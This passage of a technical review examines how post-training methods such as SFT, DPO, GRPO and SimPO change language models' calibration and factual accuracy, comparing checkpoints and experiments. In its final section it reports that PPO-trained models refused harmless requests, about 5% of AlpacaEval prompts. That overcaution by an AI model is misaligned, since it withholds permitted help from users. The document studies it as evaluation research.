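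A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had found the same problem in one of Anthropic's models. They mainly studied base models, but as a quick experiment they also tested a model that RLHF had made more helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor, but dividing its logits by 2.5, which is the same as using a temperature of 2.5, largely fixed this on three evaluations. On a question with two options, this turns a confidence of 95% into 76%, and 99% into 86%.

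The same temperature worked on all three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the model's probabilities uniformly. Kadavath and colleagues mention a similar pattern in earlier gender bias tests, where RLHF models scored much like an ordinary language model at a lower temperature. They warn, though, that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

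### Supervised fine-tuning or preference training

Both comparisons are between the base model and the finished one, so neither identifies the stage responsible. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to find it by tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B themselves and measuring its ECE after every epoch. They tested the model on predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of names in Wikipedia articles, and answering MMLU questions.

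SFT generally made calibration worse, and more epochs made it worse still, but the size of the effect depended on the data. Zhu and colleagues compared equal-sized samples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, and found that Alpaca worsened calibration more. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than before tuning, although the gain disappeared in later epochs. The loss function was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the examples. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca's answers are too alike, but they call this mostly intuition. Their explanation fits the theory's condition that the example answers used in SFT must be representative of the task.

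Zhu and colleagues then ran PPO for three epochs on the Alpaca-tuned model, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of answers. The ECE hardly changed. They conclude that RLHF might not further harm the calibration of a model that has already been instruction-tuned.

However, to save computing power, they ran PPO with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. In their SFT experiments, further epochs worsened calibration by only around 0.001 with LoRA, but visibly with full fine-tuning. LoRA may therefore explain why calibration stayed stable during PPO, but they did not run full-weight PPO to test this.

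Nakkiran and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version trained with SFT and another trained with SFT followed by DPO. To measure semantic confidence, they grouped 50 answers to each question by meaning. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. This agrees with their theory, which gives a reason to expect calibration only after training with a proper loss.

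The two studies differ in more than the algorithm. Zhu and colleagues read confidence from single tokens, which SFT can disturb by teaching a new format, whereas the other study groups answers by meaning, which removes most effects of wording. Zhu and colleagues also used a different base model, different data and a much lighter form of preference training. Both results are compatible with the fact that SFT can harm calibration under some conditions and not under others.

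Whether post-training appears to harm calibration can depend on how calibration is measured. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven open models on multiple-choice benchmarks. In several cases the ECE fell after tuning, for example in OLMo-7B on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. They then switched to static calibration error, which counts the model's confidence in every option and not just the chosen one, and read confidence from each option's letter instead of its full text, because the options' texts often overlap. With both changes, calibration was worse after tuning in every model on every task.

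The result was less uniform when Oh and Hwang made only one of the changes. When they used the static error but took confidence from the least probable part of each option's text, Mistral-7B's error fell by about 6% on two benchmarks. The ranking of models by relative damage was almost the same on every task, with OLMo-7B worst and Qwen2-72B least affected. Oh and Hwang attribute these differences mainly to each developer's data and algorithms. Model size may also contribute, since Qwen2-72B was one of the two largest models.

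Fine-tuning may even improve calibration in multimodal models. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that calibration on questions about images improved after fine-tuning more often than it worsened in LLaVA and Qwen-VL models.

### Confident errors in the Tülu 3 checkpoints

Huang and colleagues provide the most detailed sequence. They tested all four checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA and counted confident errors (wrong answers with a token confidence of at least 0.95). The table also includes the share of all confident answers that were wrong, calculated from their percentages. First-token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens, and the first-token gap is the difference between the two highest logits.

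| Checkpoint | Confident answers (% of questions) | Confident errors | Confident answers that are wrong | First-token entropy | First-token gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7% | 63 | 4% | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| SFT | 14% | 258 | 8% | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| DPO | 24% | 621 | 12% | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| RLVR | 28% | 852 | 13% | 1.94 | 2.02 |

Confident errors rose at every stage, and the final model made more than 13 times as many as the base model. Much of this increase reflects a general rise in confidence, as confident answers of all kinds, including correct ones, became about four times as common. The share of confident answers that were wrong also slightly more than tripled, which matters more for calibration. If the model had become more confident only on questions it answered correctly, that share would not have risen.

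With perfect calibration, at most 5% of answers given with 95% confidence or more would be wrong. Only the base model of the four meets this standard. The standard is a little too strict, because a geometric mean of 0.95 over a three-token answer corresponds to a probability of only 0.86 for the whole answer. The upward trend does not depend on which error limit is used.

Which stage looks worst depends on the measure. SFT multiplied the number of confident errors by 4.1, DPO by 2.4 and RLVR by 1.4, but DPO added the most errors, 363, compared with 195 for SFT and 231 for RLVR. Entropy fell furthest during SFT, while the first-token gap widened most during DPO. Some of the disagreement about which stage damages calibration could come from the use of different measures.

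The sequence also can't show that DPO is worse than another algorithm would have been, because the stages come in a fixed order and each changes the data and training settings as well as the loss. Another round of SFT instead of DPO might have raised confident errors too, since extra epochs of SFT raised the ECE in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

The order of training also makes the effect of RLVR, the last stage, hard to judge. RLVR started from a model that SFT and DPO had already sharpened, and its smaller relative effect might have been larger on a base model. Still, the increase from 621 to 852 confident errors on trivia is consistent with the prediction that the certainty a model learns during RLVR will carry over to unfamiliar questions.

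### Longer answers in the Zephyr checkpoints

Huang and colleagues also tested Zephyr, an open chat model built from Mistral-7B with SFT and then DPO. The base model made 186 confident errors, the SFT version 13 and the DPO version 655. At face value, SFT seems to have nearly eliminated these errors before DPO reintroduced them.

Most of the dip comes from longer answers. The base model typically answered in about 3 tokens, usually just a name, whereas the SFT version wrote sentences of 10 to 12 tokens. Sentences contain words that the model could easily have replaced with others, and these lower the geometric mean. If six tokens in an 11-token sentence, including the name, have a probability of 0.99 and the other five have 0.80, the geometric mean is 0.90. A wrong answer of this kind does not count as a confident error, even though the model is almost certain of the name.

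When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the dip disappeared, with 1,341 confident errors for the base model and 1,473 after SFT. The share of confident answers that were wrong also rose at the original threshold, from 6% in the base model to 14% after SFT and 17% after DPO. (The 14% is rough, because fewer than 100 of the SFT version's answers reached 0.95.)

The near fifty-fold increase that Huang and colleagues report for DPO in this lineage is therefore misleading, because it starts from the artificially low count of 13. The DPO version made 3.5 times as many confident errors as the base model. This increase is still notable because the DPO version's answers were much longer, averaging 29 tokens when right and 41 when wrong. To keep a mean of 0.95 over that many tokens, a model must assign high probability to its phrasing as well as its facts. About half of the answers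 reached the 32-token limit, but doubling it raised the rate of confident errors only from 2.99% to 3.10%.

Huang and colleagues use first-token entropy as a check because length cannot affect it. It fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT and to 0.70 after DPO. This drop is not conclusive, because the first token of a full sentence is often a word like "The", so low entropy may mean only that the model opens its answers in a standard way. The first-token gap narrowed slightly during SFT, from 1.59 to 1.47, before widening to 3.85. Nakkiran and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their SFT and DPO models also belong to the Zephyr family, and they grouped answers by meaning, so length could not dilute the confidence.

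### Conflicting counts

Huang and colleagues state in their abstract that post-training multiplies confident errors by between 10 and 35. That range may be unreliable because the paper's tables give different counts for the same models. For the Llama 3.1 base model, from which Tülu 3 starts, the number of confident errors is 38 in the main comparison, 23 in the breakdown by benchmark, and 63 in the Tülu 3 sequence. If the base count were 38 or 23 instead of 63, SFT would have multiplied confident errors by 7 or 11, respectively, instead of 4. The multiples for DPO and RLVR do not depend on the base count.

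The 35-fold increase is for Qwen3-8B, which made 50 confident errors before post-training and 1,768 after. Two other tables in the paper give 92 and 924 for what should be the same comparison, which is a 10-fold increase.

The tables conflict on whether post-training made the models more or less accurate. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% in the main comparison but rises in the breakdown by benchmark, from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. This matters because a less accurate model would make confident errors more often even if its confidence had not changed.

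The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Confident errors increase after post-training in all of these tables. Two annotators checked a random sample of 500 confident errors and confirmed that 493 were factually wrong.

### The effect of the chat template

Turning a base model into an assistant usually changes the prompt as well as the weights. Developers wrap each question in a chat template, fixed text that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Some of the apparent loss of calibration from training could come from the template.

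Huang and colleagues tested the idea by removing the template from three post-trained models.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, with template | Post-trained, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The numbers are counts of confident errors on the same 22,267 questions. Without the template, the models still made 4 to 14 times as many as their base versions, so Huang and colleagues conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence. But their counts do not support this for every model, because removing the template eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama 3. The paper describes the bare prompts as identical to those for the base models, but its appendix shows that the base models also received two worked examples and an instruction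 to answer with only a name. These additions could account for some of the remaining difference.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave MMLU questions to six base models and their post-trained versions in the same plain format, and then to the post-trained versions again with the template. As in OpenAI's plots, they counted the confidence in all four options. The table shows the ECE.

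| Model | Base | Post-trained, without template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, post-training raised the ECE by 0.131 and the template added another 0.027, so the change in weights accounts for about five sixths of the total increase. The template contributed roughly as much as post-training in the two Llama models but almost nothing in Qwen3 4B. All six models became more accurate with post-training, by 3.7 percentage points on average, but their confidence grew faster than their accuracy. The problem has persisted since GPT-4, as every post-trained model in the table has a higher ECE than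 the 0.074 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023, although the exact questions and prompts differ.

The pattern was the same when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models directly how sure they were. They tried three ways of asking: a true-or-false question about a given answer, a percentage, and a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". All six post-trained models were worse calibrated than their base versions with each method, with or without the template.

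They also found that the template inflates confidence when a proposed answer is placed in the assistant's turn. They asked the post-trained models how likely a proposed answer to a question was to be correct, placing the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. Average confidence was higher with the answer in the assistant's turn, by 16 percentage points with the true-or-false question and 27 with the verbal scale. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the average ECE by 0.10 and 0.26 respectively, without retraining.

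## Calibration when the data are fixed and the objective changes

Released checkpoints show when calibration got worse but not why. A more direct test is to train copies of one model on the same data with different objectives and compare their calibration. Researchers have done this with SFT, DPO, GRPO, PPO and SimPO, but never with all five in one study.

### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison holds constant the starting checkpoint, the training data, each model's distance from the reference model, answer length, and the tuning effort for each method.

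The starting checkpoint can matter more than the objective. Huang and colleagues ran the same single epoch of DPO on two versions of Mistral-7B. The version that started from an SFT checkpoint ended with 1,180 confident errors, and the one that started from Mistral's own instruction-tuned release ended with 1,630. No change of objective in their one-epoch runs made nearly as large a difference. A model that is already overconfident also has little calibration left to lose, so it is a poor choice for testing whether an objective harms calibration.

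Holding the data constant is difficult because each objective requires different answers to the same prompts. SFT uses only good answers, DPO pairs each good answer with a bad one, and GRPO uses answers generated by the model being trained. Researchers therefore have to supply the rejected answers for DPO, and a poor choice can put it at a disadvantage.

Equal settings don't guarantee equal movement from the reference model either, since a $\beta$ of 0.1 means something different in DPO than in SimPO. The safest design trains each objective at several strengths and compares models that have moved equally far. Comparing models after a fixed number of epochs can mislead, because one objective might not have reached its peak win rate while another is well past it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that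 DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply on every starting model tested, and that the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss was not the best one.

Answer length distorts any confidence score averaged over a whole answer, as it did for Zephyr's SFT checkpoint. Researchers can avoid this by measuring confidence on a single token.

*PORT* (2024) shows how to match tuning effort across methods. It searched for good settings separately for DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO on the same pairs, and they scored 58.9%, 56.4%, 54.6% and 55.4% respectively on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. With differences this small, a badly chosen learning rate for one method could easily change the ranking. *From Baselines to Preferences* (2026), which compares DPO, ORPO and KTO on classifying texts about mental health, also repeats the comparison with rebalanced classes to check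 whether the ranking changes.

None of the calibration experiments below meets all five conditions. Most match the number of steps or epochs, but none compares models at an equal distance from the reference model.

### SFT, GRPO and DPO on one set of questions

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO, each for 1,600 steps on the same 35,000 examples. The examples came from public benchmarks of reading comprehension, commonsense, news classification, arithmetic and trivia. SFT trained the model on the correct answers, GRPO gave it a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and DPO used the correct answer as the chosen response.

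For the classification tasks, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability of its chosen label divided by the total probability of all valid labels. For arithmetic and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over seven tests.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
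| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT did best on every measure. The paper's abstract also says that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but the averages mostly contradict this. ECE fell with both methods, and GRPO's AUROC barely moved. DPO's AUROC did fall, but nearly all of the drop comes from GSM8K, where it went from 0.773 to 0.629. On the other six tests, it averaged 0.81 both before and after.

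On the four classification tests, however, the lower ECE reflects higher accuracy and isn't evidence that the models learned to express uncertainty. Their confidence stayed close to 1 on most questions, so each extra correct answer narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. On HellaSwag, for instance, DPO raised accuracy by 9.7 percentage points and lowered ECE by 0.082. With both DPO and GRPO, ECE fell by slightly less than accuracy rose on all four tests. Xie and colleagues also attribute the lower ECE to the higher accuracy.

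It does not work for TriviaQA, where accuracy hardly changed but ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 with GRPO and 0.172 with DPO. Before training, the model was 98% confident in a group of answers of which only 34% were right. After training, its confidence still jumped from near 0 to near 1, but at about the point where half of the answers were right. A reward for correct yes-or-no verdicts should produce this pattern, because the best policy is to say "Yes" whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong, and expressing 60% confidence instead of 100% earns no extra reward. The SFT model did use the values in between. When Xie and colleagues sorted its trivia answers into ten equal groups, average confidence rose from 0.12 to 0.94 as accuracy rose from 5% to 98%.

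This is good evidence that training with cross-entropy on correct labels produces calibration and that rewarding correctness does not. It is weaker evidence about how preference optimization affects a calibrated model, because Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues also measured GLM-4-9B, whose ECE was between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four classification tests. Training that model with DPO and GRPO would have been a better test of whether they damage calibration.

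The comparison also favours SFT because the training data included questions asking whether a given answer was correct. SFT therefore applied a proper loss to the same tokens the researchers later used to measure confidence. Ordinary SFT on chat answers does not train confidence this way, and in the Tülu 3 sequence it quadrupled confident errors.

DPO was at a disadvantage. For arithmetic and trivia questions, the rejected answer was an empty string, so those pairs taught the model to prefer any answer to none, but not to tell right answers from wrong ones. The pairs for the yes-or-no questions did contrast a right verdict with a wrong one. DPO also ran at half the learning rate, and because each batch of 32 held only 16 pairs, it saw half as many examples as SFT in the same number of steps. A more even comparison might have moved its results in either direction.

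### When the model reasons before answering

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration Aware Reinforcement Learning*, compared SFT with GRPO in Qwen3 models of three sizes. They trained each model on 500 commonsense questions or 500 messages to classify as safe or unsafe, then tested it on the same task and on a similar, unseen benchmark. They measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token, such as "B" or "Unsafe".

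Averaged over the three sizes and four benchmarks, accuracy was 80% before training, 83% after SFT and 86% after GRPO. ECE fell from 0.182 to 0.063 with SFT and to 0.133 with GRPO. The calibration ranking matches Xie and colleagues', and GRPO's drop in ECE is again about what its accuracy gain alone would produce. SFT kept most of its advantage on the unfamiliar benchmarks.

To find the reason, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question from the untrained models and checked how confident each answer was. Depending on the model and the task, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the answers had a confidence above 0.99. Reinforcement learning can only make more likely what a model already produces some of the time, so GRPO had almost no moderately confident answers to reinforce.

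A second experiment suggests why. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases and was still almost certain of it. After a chain of reasoning, then, the final token mainly copies the conclusion, so its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer rather than whether the answer is right.

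That finding complicates the comparison between the objectives, because the GRPO models reasoned before they answered and the SFT models did not. Some of the difference in ECE may come from the reasoning. Testing an SFT model that reasons, or a GRPO model that answers immediately, would separate the effect of reasoning from that of the objective. Xie and colleagues' classification tests partly address this problem, since they measured confidence directly from the label and it was still near 1 after GRPO. Reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

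Other training conditions also differed. SFT ran for 5 epochs, while GRPO ran for 20 at five times the learning rate and without a KL penalty, so the GRPO models could move much further from their starting point. For both methods, the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on the test set, which inflates the results of both.

The result also depends on the confidence measure. Sixty-four samples per question are enough to calculate semantic confidence. A model can assign high probability to "B" after one chain of reasoning and to "C" after the next, and the split between these answers would still carry information about its uncertainty. The study does not report semantic confidence, so it shows that one measure of confidence fails after reasoning but does not establish whether GRPO destroys the information.

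Yaldiz and colleagues, like Xie and colleagues, expect repeated rewards to make even a calibrated model overconfident, but they leave testing this to future work.

### One division in GRPO

Both of these studies rewarded models for being right. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested a reward that favours calibration. Their models had to state the probability of an event that depends partly on chance, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability they had assigned to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so any algorithm that maximises it correctly should produce a calibrated model.

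They compared GRPO with PPO and with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which scores each answer against the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and they tested a fourth version, GRPO without that division.

In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, a minimal model chose among 99 probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. After training with GRPO, it chose 0.99 for every event more likely than not and 0.01 for the rest, with an ECE of 0.239. The ECE was 0.005 or lower with PPO, with RLOO and with GRPO without the division. All four reached 75% accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the miscalibration.

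The pattern was the same in a real task. Qwen3-4B predicted whether silencing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in human cells, and the rewards came from laboratory results. GRPO's ECE was 0.292, compared with 0.036 to 0.040 for the others, and its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.72. The gap would be smaller for a developer who chose GRPO's best checkpoint. Bereket and Leskovec used the best checkpoint for the other three methods, but for GRPO they took one from the same late point in training, well after its validation performance had started to fall, to see where it would end up.

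A small example shows what the division does. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model samples two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, 0.9 earns slightly more than 0.7 ($-0.11$ against $-0.36$). If it doesn't, 0.9 earns much less ($-2.30$ against $-1.20$). Subtracting the average of the pair gives 0.9 a score of $+0.13$ in the first case and $-0.55$ in the second, so its expected score is

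$$0.7 \times 0.13 - 0.3 \times 0.55 \approx -0.08,$$

and training correctly moves the model away from it. With only two predictions, dividing by the standard deviation turns every score into $+1$ or $-1$. The expected score of 0.9 becomes $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$, and training now favours the overconfident prediction. The division has removed the information that being wrong at 0.9 costs far more than being right at 0.9 gains.

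Larger groups reduce the effect but do not remove it. Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula in which GRPO weights scores by $1/\sigma_1$ when the event happens and by $1/\sigma_0$ when it does not, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the typical spreads of rewards within a group in each case. Once the model's predictions are mostly above 0.5, $\sigma_0$ exceeds $\sigma_1$, so the penalty for overconfidence gets less weight. The model then becomes more confident, which widens the gap between the two spreads and strengthens the bias. Their calculations show a similar bias when the reward is a Brier score, although they did not train models with that reward.

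This is the clearest case in which the algorithm alone changes calibration, because the starting model, data and reward are the same and the cause is a single step in the calculation, dividing by the standard deviation. That step probably doesn't explain the overconfidence in the other two GRPO studies. Their questions had fixed correct answers, and each answer earned a reward of 0 or 1. With such rewards, the division changes how much a question counts but not which of its answers training favours. Training without the division would still reward a model for always giving the likelier answer.

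For the same reason, PPO's good result does not show that PPO-based RLHF produces calibrated models. PPO was calibrated here because its reward was a proper scoring rule, which a reward model trained on preferences does not provide.

### More training or a different objective

Huang and colleagues come closest to testing preference objectives against training strength. They trained the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B on 3,000 preference pairs and asked each resulting model 22,267 factual questions. All the runs in the table used pairs from UltraFeedback except the one marked HH-RLHF.

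| Training | Accuracy | Confident errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.8% | 1,615 | 0.357 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.2$ | 47.4% | 1,595 | 0.370 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 47.2% | 1,630 | 0.377 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.05$ | 46.8% | 1,701 | 0.389 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$, HH-RLHF | 47.5% | 1,718 | 0.362 |
| SimPO | 45.4% | 1,687 | 0.390 |
| DPO with capped margin, $\beta=0.1$ | 47.6% | 1,591 | 0.362 |
| DPO, ten epochs | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.410 |
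| DPO with capped margin, ten epochs | 47.6% | 1,480 | 0.363 |

After one epoch the differences are small. Replacing DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ with SimPO added 57 confident errors and 0.013 to the ECE. Staying with DPO and halving $\beta$ added 71 confident errors and 0.012, so a change of setting did about as much as a change of objective. Swapping the preference data for HH-RLHF added 88 confident errors while lowering the ECE. (A second DPO run with apparently identical settings made 1,641 confident errors instead of 1,630, which gives a rough idea of the noise.)

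Huang and colleagues conclude that SimPO, which has no reference model, causes the most severe overconfidence of the one-epoch methods. However, most of the rise in its ECE comes from a 2.4-percentage-point drop in accuracy, the largest among these methods. If the models are overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. By that calculation, it was about 0.835 at the start, 0.844 after SimPO and 0.849 after DPO. SimPO also spread out the model's probabilities over the first token of the answer, raising the entropy from 0.91 to 0.99, while DPO lowered it to 0.80. In this experiment, then, SimPO reduced accuracy more than DPO did without raising average confidence more. It also ran under the same training conditions as DPO, apparently without a separate search for good settings, so better tuning might have preserved some of the accuracy.

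Ten epochs of DPO had a much larger effect than any of these changes. Confident errors peaked at 2,409 after eight epochs, 49% more than in the starting model, and accuracy had fallen by almost five points by the end. The effect on ECE is less certain. The paper's results for the ten epochs show ECE rising from 0.282 after the first to 0.410 after the last, but its other tables give about 0.377 after one epoch. If 0.377 is right, ECE rose by only 0.033, and the loss of accuracy could explain all of that rise. The 0.282 figure looks doubtful because the same row lists a first-token gap that the paper elsewhere reports for the model before any DPO.

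The capped version tests whether DPO's ever-widening margin is to blame. It replaces the scaled margin $\beta\Delta$ in the loss with

$$\min\big(\beta\Delta,\; M_{\max}\big), \qquad M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\ln |V|}\right),$$

where $H_{\text{ref}}$ is the entropy of the reference model's first token and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, its loss is flat and it stops pushing the model. At $M_0 = 3.8$, the highest ceiling corresponds to a 98% probability that a judge would prefer the chosen answer. The ceiling drops when the reference model is unsure, on the reasoning that the model should not become confident about facts it never knew.

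The cap reduced confident errors by 2% after one epoch, 35% after eight and 31% after ten, while accuracy stayed at 47.6% throughout. With the cap, the model's confidence also better separated correct from incorrect answers. Among answers given with at least 0.95 confidence, the AUROC was 0.61 in the reference model, 0.56 after standard DPO and 0.71 after capped DPO.

A ceiling reduced confident errors, but making it depend on the reference model's uncertainty seems to add nothing. In a trial on 2,000 questions, standard DPO made 153 confident errors, and DPO with a fixed ceiling made 142. Nine versions with a variable ceiling each made between 138 and 143.

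These runs suggest that strength of training matters more than the choice between DPO and SimPO, but the objective still matters. Standard and capped DPO differ only in their loss, and their results diverged when training ran long enough for many pairs to reach the cap. Ten passes over 3,000 pairs is a deliberate stress test, however. Stopping after one epoch without the cap gives most of its benefit, with 1,630 confident errors and 47.2% accuracy, compared with 1,480 and 47.6% after ten capped epochs.

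The evidence for runaway growth also comes mostly from Mistral, since Qwen3-8B showed none. In runs that started from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, a second epoch raised confident errors from 102 to 132 with DPO and from 91 to 94 with the cap. This result is in the same direction, but the counts are small.

### KTO, ORPO and IPO

No published experiment appears to train KTO, ORPO or IPO alongside DPO on the same data and compare the models' calibration. *Cal-DPO* (2024) offers "calibrated" versions of DPO and IPO, but it calibrates the implicit reward, which is the score that DPO derives from an answer's log-ratio. This score has no direct connection with how often the model is right.

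Karouzos and colleagues have done most of the necessary training. They tuned the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B with SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO on shared preference data. They evaluated win rates, safety and the diversity of answers, so a calibration test on these models would be a natural next step.

Testing IPO would be especially informative because it has a finite target margin, as Raheja and Pochhi describe. The closest available evidence comes from capped DPO. If IPO behaves similarly, its calibration should be close to DPO's after one epoch and clearly better after many. The comparison is loose because IPO reduces a margin that overshoots the target, whereas capped DPO only stops increasing it.

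Xie and colleagues' SFT result only slightly supports the prediction that ORPO causes less overconfidence than DPO, because their labels recorded which answers were true, not which ones a judge preferred. There is no experimental evidence here for or against the prediction that KTO leads to high confidence.

A suitable experiment could start from an SFT checkpoint with reasonable calibration, train with every objective on the same pairs at three or four strengths, and plot ECE and AUROC against the KL divergence from the reference model. This need not take much compute, since each of Huang and colleagues' one-epoch runs on 3,000 pairs took 187 training steps.

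## Factual accuracy when the data are fixed and the objective changes

A badly calibrated model can still answer most questions correctly, so the calibration experiments don't show whether the objective changes accuracy. Accuracy comparisons are more common and cover KTO, ORPO and IPO as well as DPO and PPO. In most of them, the preference data or the starting model affected the scores more than the algorithm did. Some of the scores can also rise without the model learning any new facts.

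### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. They started from Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-7B after SFT on AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. They trained a copy with each method on the same set of about 20,000 preference pairs, roughly half from AlpacaFarm and half about safety. To score factuality, they had Llama 3.1 70B compare each answer with a reference answer and counted how often it rated the model's answer at least as good as the reference.

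The table shows the results for new AlpacaFarm prompts, which resemble the training data, and for AlpacaEval, a different set of instructions. The models sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so they drew each token with the probability they assigned to it. For "Best of 16", the SFT model generates 16 answers with no further training, and PPO's reward model picks one. The conciseness score comes from the same judge.

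| Method | Factuality, familiar prompts | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Drop | Conciseness, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 0.797 | 0.669 | 0.128 | 0.319 |
| DPO | 0.765 | 0.662 | 0.103 | 0.256 |
| Best of 16 | 0.756 | 0.626 | 0.130 | 0.335 |
| ORPO | 0.776 | 0.621 | 0.155 | 0.441 |
| SFT | 0.740 | 0.605 | 0.135 | 0.487 |
| PPO | 0.776 | 0.589 | 0.188 | 0.561 |

The trained models scored about the same on familiar prompts, but on new prompts, DPO's and KTO's scores fell least. This ranking partly depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, where a model nearly always outputs its most likely token, scores fell by 0.125 for KTO, 0.141 for SFT, 0.146 for DPO, 0.160 for ORPO and 0.173 for PPO.

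Chance could explain many of these differences. With 1,033 familiar prompts and 805 from AlpacaEval, each drop has a standard error of about 0.02, before counting variation between training runs. DPO's lead over KTO at the higher temperature is 0.025, and SFT's lead over DPO at the lower one is 0.005. Only PPO's disadvantage at temperature 1.0 is clearly larger than the noise.

The drop is also an awkward measure because a method that scores well on familiar prompts can lose more points. At temperature 0.1, ORPO's score dropped more than DPO's but was still higher on AlpacaEval (0.642 against 0.634).

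Longer answers may account for much of the ranking. Janiak and colleagues define factuality as the accuracy and completeness of a response, so an answer that covers more of the request can win without containing fewer errors. In the table, the factuality order on AlpacaEval is almost exactly the reverse of the conciseness order. DPO and KTO, the two least concise methods, rank highest, and PPO, the most concise, ranks last. DPO and KTO had a larger lead on a set of harder, multi-step instructions, where completeness should matter most, with 0.850 for DPO and 0.858 for KTO, compared with 0.758 for SFT and 0.754 for PPO.

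An inconsistency in the paper suggests the same thing. PPO's factuality score on AlpacaEval at temperature 0.1 is 0.657 in one table and 0.589 in another, while its conciseness is 0.171 in the first and 0.584 in the second. The first pair of scores may come from an older PPO model built by the makers of AlpacaFarm, which the paper mentions for its long answers. If so, a wordy PPO model scored about as high on factuality as KTO, which scored 0.658.

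The objective made no visible difference in the experiment's one test aimed at fabrication. The models summarised Reddit posts, and a separate classifier checked each summary for claims that the post did not support. At temperature 0.1, SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO all scored between 0.828 and 0.832.

The training settings also differed, with PPO's learning rate ten times that of DPO and KTO. Janiak and colleagues tuned PPO's penalty to keep its KL divergence below 6, because models with higher divergence refused too many harmless requests. They set no such limit for the other algorithms. Even with this limit, PPO was marked down for refusing on 5.2% of AlpacaEval prompts at temperature 1.0, compared with 2.2% for DPO and 0.9% for KTO. Refusals could account for part of PPO's low score, since they don't answer the question.

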